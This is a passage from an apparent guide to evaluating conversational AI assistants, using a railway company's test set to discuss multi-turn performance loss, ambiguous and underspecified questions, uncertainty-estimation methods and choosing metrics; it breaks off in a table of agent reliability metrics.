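| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
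| Describing tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The study tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, the models kept 95.1% of their full performance in the concatenated condition but lost 39% in the split condition. Rewording therefore explains about 5 of those 39 percentage points, and most of the rest comes from spreading the instruction over several turns. The 95.1% is high partly because the automatic check had already removed instructions on which rewording hurt performance badly. This filtering makes the comparison with the split condition cleaner, but it also means that the 95.1% doesn't show how well models cope with rewording in general.

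Models with high single-turn scores still scored much lower in the split condition. On tool calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 in the full condition to 36.3, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 95.0 to 71.0.

The scoring rule favours the split condition, because a model can answer after every piece and only its best answer counts. In the other two conditions it gets one attempt. This makes the study's reported loss harder to dismiss, but the rule would not suit the railway company. A passenger who receives a wrong answer in the third message may buy the wrong ticket before the right answer arrives in the fifth. The company should score every answer that a passenger could act on.

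### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times in each condition, because a model can respond differently to the same messages. For the set of scores S from one instruction, they define

aptitude A = 90th percentile of S,

unreliability U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S.

Aptitude describes a good run, and unreliability is the distance between a good run and a bad one. They average both over all the instructions. These measures can separate systems that have the same mean:

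| Scores in ten runs | Mean | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six runs score 100 and four score 0 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| All ten runs score 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The first system can do the whole task, but four users in ten get nothing useful. The second always produces the same partly correct result. Starting again might help users who got nothing from the first system, but it would not help users of the second.

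Aptitude fell by 16% on average from the full to the split condition, and unreliability rose by 112%. In split conversations, a good run and a bad run of the same instruction were about 50 points apart. Laban and colleagues conclude that performance drops mostly because models become less reliable, and only slightly because they lose ability.

I think this conclusion depends heavily on the choice of percentiles. Four of the six tasks are scored either 0 or 100. With ten runs and the usual way of interpolating percentiles, every instruction with two to eight successes gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A model that falls from ten successes to two therefore shows no loss of aptitude. The result does establish that the models could still complete most of the tasks on some attempts. An evaluator who uses pass-or-fail items should also report the number of successful runs, as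 when agents repeat a whole task.

In the full condition, setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. But in the split condition, unreliability stayed at about 30 points even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Some randomness remains at temperature zero, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

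### Recovering from an early answer

Models often answered before they had enough information. In the Python and mathematics conversations, the average score was 30.9 when the model first answered in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it first answered in the last fifth. Early answers may not have caused the lower scores, because some instructions may both invite early answers and be harder. On four of the tasks, however, answers grew longer with each attempt, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than single-turn answers. Laban and colleagues suggest that the models kept material based on old assumptions and added to it, which would help explain why early answers went with lower scores.

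They also tested recovery more directly by ending each split conversation with a message stating that the model's earlier answers were wrong and listing all the pieces again. Across four tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 in the concatenated condition, 59.1 in the split condition and 76.6 with the extra message. That message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining gap of about 14 points below the concatenated condition probably comes from what was already in the conversation. The railway company could test recovery by adding the same kind of message to its own items.

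Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used finished conversations to test how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They kept the user's messages, replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing every earlier reply removes useful work as well as mistakes, which may partly explain the small gain.

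The team then took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the full instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved the result. Some of these conversations would have improved by luck on a second attempt, because the team chose ones that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each. In a control with one model, Qwen3-14B, edited replays still improved more than unedited ones. Some early replies therefore do seem to cause later failures, but in fewer than 63.7% of these conversations.

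### Newer models and other kinds of system

The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. The committee that gave the study one of two Outstanding Paper awards at the ICLR conference discussed the models' age and judged that the method and conclusions remained relevant to current models (*Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026).

Laban's team has since repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, published in February 2026, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the 39% compares the split condition with the full condition, while the article describes the new test as comparing the split condition with the concatenated condition. Measured against the concatenated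 condition, the original loss would have been about 36%.

The loss also varies with the task. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) studied systems that search a collection of documents before answering. They turned 750 questions that require several facts into split conversations and tested ten models with seven search methods and with no search at all, in 1.5 million simulated conversations. Answer quality fell by an average of 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. Unreliability rose by 47%. The answers are short and the metric gives credit for partly correct words, so the smaller loss doesn't show that these systems are more coherent than the ones Laban and colleagues tested.

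Handa and Azad used the same three conditions to separate two causes of low scores. Some systems lost much of their performance between the full and concatenated conditions because the search returned different documents for the reworded question. Others found the right documents but failed to combine the evidence over several turns. Fixing the first problem requires changing the search, while fixing the second requires changing how the model uses the documents it finds. A company that tested only split conversations would see a low score in both cases and not know which part to fix.

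HippoRAG2, the search method with the best single-turn score, also lost the most points in conversation. Dense retrieval and ToG-2 scored almost the same on complete questions (45.4 and 44.4) but lost 6.0 and 3.7 points in conversation.

Training can remove much of the loss. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first learned from examples to wait or ask for missing details. They then learned to match, at the end of a split conversation, the answers they themselves gave when all the pieces came in one message. The recovery rate measures how much of the gap the training closed:

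R = [P(split, after) − P(split, before)] / [P(single turn, before) − P(split, before)].

If a model scores 90 in a single turn and 60 in split conversations, and training raises the 60 to 84, R is 24/30, or 80%. On the mathematics task, the five models recovered 75% to 100% of the gap and reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. With a little more training, they also recovered most of the gap on database queries and tool calls.

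This is good evidence that the models could already solve the problems but failed to do so in conversation, and weaker evidence that they became coherent in a broader sense. The same procedure split requests into pieces for both the training and test conversations, and the last piece always completes the request. A model can therefore do well by learning to wait for the last piece before answering, and the scoring rule doesn't penalise unnecessary waiting.

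An evaluator can include conversations that give the model enough information early, so that the model can't tell from a message's position whether it has enough to answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), 21% of the conversations are of this kind.

### Objections to split conversations

Laban and colleagues accept that revealing a request in tiny pieces can look unrealistic, and even adversarial. To find out how much the size of the pieces matters, they took 31 instructions with exactly eight pieces and regrouped each into versions with one to eight pieces. They ran these versions with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The table shows unreliability in points.

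| Number of pieces | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 49 | 65 | 71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32 | 45 | 58 | 56 |

Splitting an instruction into just two messages greatly increased unreliability, so the effect isn't limited to instructions split into tiny pieces. Laban and colleagues also conclude that the number of pieces makes little difference beyond two, which fits GPT-4o-mini better than GPT-4o, whose unreliability kept rising. They add that instructions with eight pieces are more complex than usual, since most have three to five, so splitting a simpler instruction in two might increase unreliability less.

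Splitting can also produce faulty items. Eight people audited the 504 conversations originally in *Knowing When Not to Answer* and found that the labels repeatedly treated details as necessary when they only confirmed what anyone would assume. If a passenger asks for the fare for "a ticket" and later adds that it is for one person, an assistant that had already priced one ticket was right to do so. After repairs and deletions, 423 conversations remained. Another 58 had been removed because the question came last, which left the assistant with a list of facts and no task until the final message.

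The simulator can make mistakes too, for instance by revealing only half of a piece. Laban and colleagues reviewed several hundred conversations by hand and found errors in fewer than 5% of them, and errors that put the assistant at a disadvantage in fewer than 2%. Even if each of those had turned a success into a failure, they could explain only a small part of a 39% loss.

The objection that simulated users differ from real ones is harder to answer. Laban and colleagues describe their study as a controlled stress test rather than a measurement of ordinary conversations. They argue that it probably underestimates the problem, because their simulated user always supplies everything the assistant needs, never changes its mind and never gives up in frustration.

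Simulated users can give a misleading picture of how well a customer-service agent would perform with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves a customer. The simulators were too cooperative, too uniform in style and rarely vague or frustrated, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. However, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks, found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on the hardest ones. Simulated users were also a poorer substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American English than for others.

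Real users often object to wrong answers, whereas Laban and colleagues' simulator did so only occasionally in these split conversations. A passenger with a bicycle who is offered a train that doesn't carry bicycles will often point it out, which gives the assistant a clear signal to start again. I would therefore treat the 39% as evidence that the weakness exists, without assuming that real losses are larger or smaller. The railway company can have a few dozen people play passengers in the same test conversations and check whether its simulator gives similar results.

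Researchers also disagree about what causes the loss. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to the model misreading what the user wants. Adding a second component that rewrites the user's messages as one explicit instruction reduced the loss considerably. This result fits the high scores in the concatenated condition, and it doesn't undermine the measurement. If the company's assistant will run without such a component, passengers will experience the loss whatever its cause.

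### Requirements that change

Split instructions test whether a model can combine information, and sometimes whether it can abandon its own early guess. They don't test whether it can track a changing requirement, because every piece of the instruction remains true until the end of the conversation. A model would do well by simply combining everything the user had written.

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called IntentFlux by turning tasks that a program can score into conversations in which the user replaces or withdraws some of the requirements. The final task stays the same, so the original scoring rules still apply and the single-turn version serves as the comparison. In an initial set of 627 cases, the mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the amount of outdated information in the conversations increased. The researchers then tested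 eight models on both versions of the same final tasks. The models produced fully correct solutions significantly less often when they had to work out the requirements from a changing conversation.

Zhang and colleagues also gave models a correct statement of the final requirements. This improved performance, but not to the single-turn level, so losing track of the current requirements explains only part of the loss. Similarly, GPT-4o did not fully recover when Laban and colleagues repeated every piece at the end.

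The railway company can write its own matched sets following this pattern. In the first version, the passenger asks for direct trains only, discusses luggage and then asks for a train home. In the second, the passenger also says halfway through that one change would be fine. A third version puts the final requirements in a single message. If the fastest train home involves one change, the assistant should leave it out in the first version and offer it in the second. An assistant that forgets requirements will fail the first version, and one that keeps applying them after the passenger has relaxed them will fail the second.

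## Ambiguous test cases

The supplier's dataset has 31 ambiguous questions among its 1,000 items, and only six of them have a clear version. Many datasets contain few questions labelled as ambiguous, partly because builders remove ambiguous questions.

### How dataset builders remove ambiguity

Suppose five people each write the correct response to "Can I change my ticket on the day?" Three take "the day" to mean the day of travel, and two take it to mean the day of purchase. A dataset builder who wants one correct answer per item will usually either drop the question or adopt the majority's answer. Dropping such questions means the dataset can't test how an assistant handles ambiguity. Adopting the majority's answer is worse, because an assistant that asks which day the passenger means loses a mark. Unless the builder kept all five responses, nobody can undo either decision later.

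Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, examined NQ-Open, a benchmark made from questions that people had typed into Google. Earlier question-answering tasks assumed that each question had a single clear answer. But when five people answered each NQ-Open test question, two of their answers matched only 49.2% of the time on average, largely because many of the questions were ambiguous. (The comparison looked for identical text, so differences in wording also lowered the figure.)

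Dataset builders sometimes have a good reason to remove ambiguity. For *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) wanted clear questions with several correct answers, such as who judged the first season of a talent show. When they adapted items from an older dataset, they had a language model remove the ambiguous questions. Their dataset suits its purpose, but it can't test how a system handles ambiguity.

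A builder can keep the disagreement by storing the distribution of labels, here 60% for the day of travel and 40% for the day of purchase. The evaluator can then decide, for example, that an assistant should ask which reading is meant or cover both whenever the less common reading has at least 20% support. This requires many annotators. If 20% of people would choose a reading, the chance that none of five annotators chooses it is 0.8⁵, or 33%, compared with about 1% for 20 annotators. Annotators also disagree because of carelessness or poor instructions, so the builder should ask for their reasons before treating a split as ambiguity.

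Agreement among annotators also doesn't prove that a question is clear. One of Min and colleagues' examples asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November, so either date could be correct, but annotators who didn't look this up might all give the same one.

### Four reasons for an uncertain answer

An assistant may have no single settled answer for at least four reasons, which call for different responses.

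| Reason | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous input | "Can I change my ticket on the day?" | Cover both readings, or ask which day |
| Underspecified input | "How much will I get back?", with no booking number | Ask for the booking number |
| Output variability | "Name a train to York that takes bicycles", when three do | Name any of the three |
| The assistant's own ignorance | "Which platform does the 14:10 use?", when the assistant has no platform data | Look it up, or admit to not knowing |

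A clarifying question helps only if the passenger has the missing information. Answering every possible reading of a request works well when there are two short answers, but not when a passenger gives no booking number and could be asking about any of thousands of bookings.

Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, use a formula from earlier work to separate uncertainty that comes from the question from the rest:

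H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + E[H(Y | x, C)].

Here x is the question, Y is the answer and C is a clarification of the question. H is entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over different answers. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that a clarification would remove, and the second is the average amount that would remain.

Suppose an assistant is equally likely to answer yes or no, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Clarification removes the whole bit if the assistant would answer yes under one reading and no under the other, but removes nothing if the question is already clear and the assistant doesn't know the rule. A single uncertainty score would be 1 bit in both cases. The formula still doesn't separate all four reasons, because ignorance and output variability both remain after clarification.

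### Writing down every reading

Min and colleagues built their dataset by annotating 14,042 NQ-Open questions with their possible readings. Workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When they found more than one, they wrote a slightly edited version of the question for each answer, so that only that answer was correct. For the development and test questions, two workers did this separately and a third person checked and combined their work.

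More than half of the development and test questions had several answers. In the training set, where one worker handled each question and nobody checked the result, the share was 47%. Min and colleagues suggest that single workers missed some readings. The measured amount of ambiguity therefore depends partly on how hard the annotators look for it.

The scoring rule compares the system's answers with the annotated ones. If a system gives m answers, k of which are correct and distinct, and the annotators found n, then

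precision P = k/m, recall R = k/n, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

If a question has two correct answers, a system that gives one of them and no other answer has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A system that instead asks "Do you mean the premiere or the general release?" scores 0 because it gives no answers. Min and colleagues chose this scoring rule because they wanted users to get a complete answer immediately, so an evaluator who accepts clarifying questions needs a different one.

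*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides data for such a rule. It has 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a reference clarifying question that a language model drafted and people revised where necessary. Some clarifying questions are hard to grade even with a reference. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) leaves out ambiguous questions for which the reference would only be a general request for more detail, because such a reference is little help in judging whether a system asked a good question. It also leaves out clear but open-ended questions, because nobody could list all their correct answers.

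### Adding clear questions and other reasons to abstain

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contains about 12,000 queries, some ambiguous and some clear. Including clear queries can expose a system that always asks for clarification. Each ambiguous query comes with a suitable clarifying question and belongs to one of eight categories, such as words with several meanings, unclear pronouns, and missing times or places. Four language experts checked each item, and a fifth resolved their disagreements.

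The clear queries don't always closely match the ambiguous ones. The four categories for missing details share a single set of 3,884 clear queries, because category-specific ones were hard to write. A model might therefore tell the two groups apart partly by topic or style. Some labels are also debatable. "Suggest me some gifts for my mother" counts as ambiguous because it omits her preferences, but many people would rather see a few suggestions first. The models tested, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, were poor at identifying ambiguity, but they are long out of date.

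*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the situations in which a system shouldn't simply answer. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorts the questions into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. A maths problem that omits a necessary number has missing context. A question has unclear intent if it doesn't show what the user wants.

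For three of the datasets, the team paired ordinary maths and science questions with copies that leave out everything before the final question. A model is supposed to answer the original and abstain on the copy. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. A model that always abstains has perfect recall but low precision.

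"I don't know", a caveat and a clarifying question all count as abstention, so the scores don't show whether a model chose the right one. For example, when a passenger forgets to give a booking number, asking for it is more helpful than saying "I don't know".

Recall varied from almost perfect on one dataset to almost zero on another, so an average would depend heavily on which datasets it included. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were based on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) suggests that such models can often represent internally that a problem has no solution, yet still fail to abstain.

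These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but some newer ones have similar problems. *Knowing When Not to Answer* tested four small models from more recent families on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. The models responded correctly 32% to 43% of the time. A one-line instruction about abstaining raised this to 58% to 66%, so an evaluator should test a system with the instructions it will have when deployed.

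### When deleting details misfires

Deleting details is a quick way to make underspecified test cases, but the result may still be answerable. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed roughly the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 medical conversations. A good response would acknowledge the gap, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question.

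Afrasyab then audited 33 of the shortened conversations. The program had cut 24 of them in the middle of a word, which could give a model a cue that something was missing. Fourteen could still be answered without the missing text. Seven were administrative or rewriting tasks, for which medical uncertainty was the wrong thing to test. Some had more than one of these problems. Afrasyab was the only auditor, so another doctor might have counted differently.

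A second experiment shows how much this can distort a score. When Afrasyab removed the patient descriptions from questions in MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, four models gave a confident answer 10% to 20% of the time instead of choosing "not enough information". On another benchmark, MedMCQA, they did so 86% to 92% of the time. The rate was higher because MedMCQA questions are short, and many can be answered without the deleted text. Kirichenko and colleagues' deletion rule carries a similar risk, since the text before a question isn't always needed to answer it.

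Judging the responses is difficult too. Two doctors graded 50 responses from the first experiment. One approved 52% and the other 70%, and they agreed on 74%. Four language models, acting as judges, approved between 66% and 84%. When GPT-5.5 judged its own responses, it rated 14% of them overconfident, which made it seem the second most cautious of the four models. According to the other three judges, 30% were overconfident. An evaluator who uses a language model as a judge should choose one from a different developer than the model being tested and check its judgments against people's.

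### Matched triplets

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that the mix of test items can change which method looks best. It compares methods for estimating how uncertain a language model is about its answer. A company might use such an estimate to decide when its assistant should withhold an answer or refer a passenger to staff.

The researchers began with 592 MAQA questions that had several correct answers. GPT-5 rewrote each one in three ways, and people accepted, edited or rejected the rewrites.

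- The clear version has exactly one correct answer.
- The several-answer version asks for any one of the correct answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- The ambiguous version is the clear version without a key detail. For example, "primarily spoken in the Jammu region" becomes "mainly spoken in that region", and the system should ask which region the user means.

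Many of the ambiguous versions are underspecified, in the terms of the table above. The ambiguous versions were also the hardest to write. GPT-5 often removed so much that only "Who said that?" was left, or so little that the answer was still obvious. People edited 218 of the 592 ambiguous versions and rejected 26, compared with 67 edited and 28 rejected among the clear versions. The team discarded every triplet with a rejected version, which left 539.

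The researchers tested 16 methods on five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. Some methods use the probability that the model assigns to its words. Others generate several responses and measure how much they agree, and a third group combines the two. The last method, verbalised confidence, prompts the model to state the probability that its answer is correct.

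The score is the prediction rejection ratio. The evaluator discards responses one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and tracks the share of correct responses among the rest. The area under this curve is then compared with the areas for random discarding and for perfect discarding, in which every wrong response goes first:

PRR = (area for the method − area for random) / (area for perfect − area for random).

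A PRR of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose a model gives four responses, two of them right, and the evaluator discards up to three. Perfect discarding leaves 50%, 67%, 100% and 100% correct after zero, one, two and three discards, an average of 79%. Random discarding leaves 50% on average at every step. A method that discards a wrong response, then a right one, then the other wrong one leaves 50%, 67%, 50% and 100%, an average of 67%. Using these averages in place of the areas gives the method a PRR of about 0.57.

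The only correct response to an ambiguous question is to ask for clarification or decline to answer, so a good method should assign high uncertainty to any definite answer. The table shows the average PRR across the five models for five of the methods.

| Method | Clear only | Several answers only | Clear and ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
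| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| CoCoA with token entropy | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.400 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Monte Carlo sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |

Verbalised confidence ranks second of the 16 methods on clear questions but last on questions with several valid answers. Semantic density, which checks whether other likely responses mean the same as the main one, falls from first on clear questions to tenth on the full mix. Monte Carlo sequence entropy, which averages the improbability of several sampled responses, ranks first on the full mix but seventh on clear questions. A company that tested only clear questions would therefore probably choose the wrong method for a service that receives all three kinds of question.

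Only 0.001 separates the top two methods in the full-mix ranking, which is too small a gap to justify choosing one over the other. The large drops are more informative, but they vary from model to model. On GPT-4.1, verbalised confidence falls from 0.855 on clear questions to 0.295 on those with several answers, where it still ranks second because the other methods also do badly.

The researchers also tried five of the methods on two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. All five again scored lower on the full mix than on clear questions. Verbalised confidence fell the least, and on both models it ranked fourth of the five on clear questions but first on the full mix. The methods' ranking on the older models did not hold for these newer ones.

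### Why an ambiguous question can produce a confident answer

When a question has several valid answers, a model looks less certain than it should. Uncertainty is often measured as the negative natural logarithm of the answer's probability. If a question has N equally good answers and the model gives each a probability of 1/N, this measure equals log N. With eight valid answers, that is about 2.1, even though the model gives only valid answers. Its answers will also differ when the question is repeated, and methods based on agreement between answers treat those differences as a sign of ignorance.

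Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that agreement between responses predicted correctness well even when questions had several answers. This may be because they asked for all the correct answers. A model that knew the full list should give much the same response each time, whereas a model asked for just one answer can give a different correct one each time.

Ambiguity has the opposite effect if the model interprets the question in only one way, because its responses then agree and have high probability. *Why Don't You Know?* measured lower uncertainty for answers to ambiguous questions than for wrong answers to other questions. These methods examine the model's answers, so they can't detect an interpretation that doesn't affect them.

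The five main models asked for clarification on 0% to 3.5% of the ambiguous questions. This is weak evidence about their normal behaviour, because the prompt told them to reply in one sentence and "Provide only the answer". A model that followed those instructions closely would not ask for clarification. The result does apply to a service whose instructions require short, direct answers.

### Whether it helps to know that a question is ambiguous

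According to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026), Tomov and colleagues (2026) showed theoretically that methods based on agreement are guaranteed to track a model's ignorance only when the data contain no ambiguity or other inherent uncertainty. In their experiments, such methods were little better than chance on ambiguous questions. Performance fell less in *Why Don't You Know?*, perhaps because half the questions in its mixed set were clear.

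Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to improve the predictions by taking ambiguity into account. They trained one network to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, then combined the two:

predicted error = (1 − a) × clear network + a × ambiguous network,

where a is the estimated probability that the question is ambiguous. With semantic entropy as the only measure of uncertainty, this raised the PRR for Qwen3-14B from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA's questions, and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

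The improvement was much smaller when the networks used all six uncertainty measures in the study, with PRR rising from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA and from 0.787 to 0.795 on TriviaQA. For semantic entropy, the estimated probabilities also worked better than the true ambiguity labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. It may also carry other clues about whether the answer is wrong, in which case only part of the gain comes from ambiguity.

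The two studies also define an error differently. Staliūnaitė and colleagues accept an answer that is correct under at least one reading, while *Why Don't You Know?* marks every definite answer to an ambiguous question as wrong. The first rule suits a company that wants to know whether an answer is defensible, and the second suits one that wants its assistant to find out what the passenger meant.

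### Scoring an assistant that asks

Suppose the railway company tests two assistants on 80 clear and 20 ambiguous questions. System A always answers and gets 72 of the clear questions right. System B asks for clarification on 18 of the ambiguous questions but also on 12 of the clear ones. It answers the other 68 clear questions and gets 62 right. At first, the company gives no marks for asking about a clear question or for guessing on an ambiguous one.

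| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear questions correct | 72 of 80 (90%) | 62 of 80 (77.5%) |
| Ambiguous questions correct | 0 of 20 (0%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| All questions correct | 72 of 100 (72%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

A scores higher if the dataset has only clear questions, and B scores higher on the full set. If a share q of the questions is ambiguous, A's score is 0.9(1 − q) and B's is 0.775(1 − q) + 0.9q. The scores are equal when q is about 12%. Whoever chooses q can therefore determine which system scores higher, even if the responses stay the same.

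Builders often choose the mix of clear and ambiguous questions for convenience. *Why Don't You Know?* has equal numbers of each because that makes the comparison cleaner, but no real service is likely to receive exactly that mix. AmbigQA's questions come from real searches, but the 50% or more classed as ambiguous include some with distinctions that many users wouldn't care about. The company should report results for clear and ambiguous questions separately, then use its own passengers' messages to estimate q.

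The ranking depends on the scoring rule as well as the mix of questions. Suppose each ambiguous question has two equally likely readings, and the company gives a mark for any answer that fits what the passenger meant. A would guess right on about ten of the 20 ambiguous questions, for a total of 82. B would guess on only two, get about one right, and score 81. A now wins on the same set of questions because lucky guesses earn marks.

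Percentages also don't show how bad each mistake is. With lucky guesses counted as correct, A gives 18 wrong answers and asks no questions, while B gives seven wrong answers and asks 30 questions. Assuming that passengers always reply and then get the right answer, B is better if 11 wrong answers are worse than 30 questions, so a wrong answer must be more than about 2.7 times as bad as a question. If only 5% of messages are ambiguous, the threshold rises to about 4, because more of B's questions are needless.

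Buying the wrong ticket is probably much more than four times as bad for a passenger as answering a question, so the company would choose B in either case. Someone who wants a quick list of gift ideas might prefer A. If passengers often leave when the assistant asks something, the company should give each question a larger penalty in the calculation.

### Questions that become clear during a conversation

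An assistant may need to ask for clarification at the start of a conversation and answer three messages later. *Knowing When Not to Answer* tests this with conversations in which the user reveals one requirement per message. It labels 1,661 points in these conversations by whether the assistant has enough information to answer yet.

The dataset's controls, in which the user gives enough information early, don't remove every shortcut. A rule based only on how far through the conversation a message comes predicts the labels with a score of 0.934, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A real assistant couldn't use this rule, because the length of a conversation isn't known in advance, but a simple classifier that uses only the words in the user's messages scores 0.91. An evaluator should try such rules on a new dataset and add more controls if the rules score too high.

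The simulated user answers clarifying questions, but only with requirements that it hasn't yet revealed. A person judged 56 of 60 exchanges with it to be correct. If the user couldn't answer, asking would only delay the conversation. When the user could reply, the success rate of a system that asked at selected points rose by 10 percentage points for one model and 19 for another.

Asking at the right time still didn't guarantee a better result. The researchers used the true labels to make four models ask whenever information was missing. Compared with the models' normal behaviour, final success rose from 60% to 68% for Granite 4.1 and from 51% to 66% for Gemma 4, but fell from 76% to 72% for Qwen 3.5. Asking at random points was far worse for all four models. The evaluator should therefore record whether the assistant asked when it needed to and whether it used the reply correctly.

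Some of these conversations test whether models ask about missing requirements in code. The user requests a small Python function and reveals its requirements one at a time. A program runs the finished function on a range of inputs and compares the results with those of a correct version. When nothing prompted them to ask, the four models answered too early in 92% to 99% of conversations across the coding, maths and sentence-writing tasks combined.

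These models wrote single functions from a conversation. A coding agent that works on a whole project can also search the files, so it may be able to find a missing requirement without asking. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a refund button but doesn't mention the £10 fee. To test whether the agent asks when it should, an evaluation needs at least two versions of the task. In one, the fee is in a project file, and the agent should find it. In the other, only the developer knows the fee, and the agent should ask before it writes the code.

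## Choosing metrics the dataset can support

An evaluator can calculate the percentage of correct answers from almost any scored dataset. Most other metrics need more information, such as results from a second run of each test case or a record of how confident the system was. Without that information, the metric either can't be calculated or is meaningless, so the evaluator should choose metrics while the test cases can still be changed.

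| Metric | What the data must contain | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | One right answer per item, in a form a program can recognise | Correct answers in other words count as wrong |
| Outcome consistency | At least two runs of each item under the same conditions | Every system gets a perfect score |
| Robustness ratio | Baseline and altered versions of the same tasks | A change in accuracy may come from the tasks themselves |
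| Calibration | A confidence for each response, and both successes and failures | A system that is always certain may never be caught out |
| Worst-group accuracy | A group label on every item | A group with no items can't be the worst |
| Severity | Tasks on which the system could do harm | The system looks harmless because it had no opportunity |
| Failure rate in use | The number of failures and the amount of use | A busier system looks worse |

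Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, illustrate the last row with self-driving cars on public roads in California. Four companies reported 479 occasions on which a car left autonomous mode. Ranking the companies by that count gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile, and the second ranking requires a record of the miles driven.

### When the metric comes first

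A designer who starts with a convenient metric tends to write items that suit it. Suppose the railway company decides to score everything by exact match. "What is the fee for refunding a Flexible ticket?" works well because the answer is always £10. But a good response to "Can I change my ticket on the day?" may cover both readings or ask a clarifying question, in any number of wordings, so the company drops that item, along with most of its conversations. It ends up with short questions that have single answers, without ever having decided that ambiguity was unimportant.

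In Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, 40.7% used exact match alone and 81.3% used it at least partly, while 17.1% used a language model as a judge and 13.0% used human ratings. These figures are consistent with the idea that easy scoring shapes datasets, but they don't prove it, because exact match is the right choice for some tests, such as arithmetic. The benchmarks also date from 2018 to 2024, and model-based judges have probably become more common since. Bean and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions are easy to score but rarely resemble real use, while free-text responses are more realistic but harder to score.

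Exact match can badly underestimate accuracy on items that don't suit it, such as open-ended questions. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) tried it on 141 open-ended answers, 115 of them correct. It rejected 48 of the correct answers, so measured accuracy was 48% when true accuracy was 82%. A looser rule, which accepts any response that contains the reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two of the 26 wrong ones, for a measured accuracy of 70%.

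### Twelve metrics for agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, from a team at Princeton University, proposes twelve metrics for agents in four dimensions.

| Dimension | Metrics | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar cost | Several identical runs of each task |
| Robustness | Accuracy under tool faults, changed environments and reworded instructions | Baseline and altered runs |
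| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Confidence and outcome for each task |
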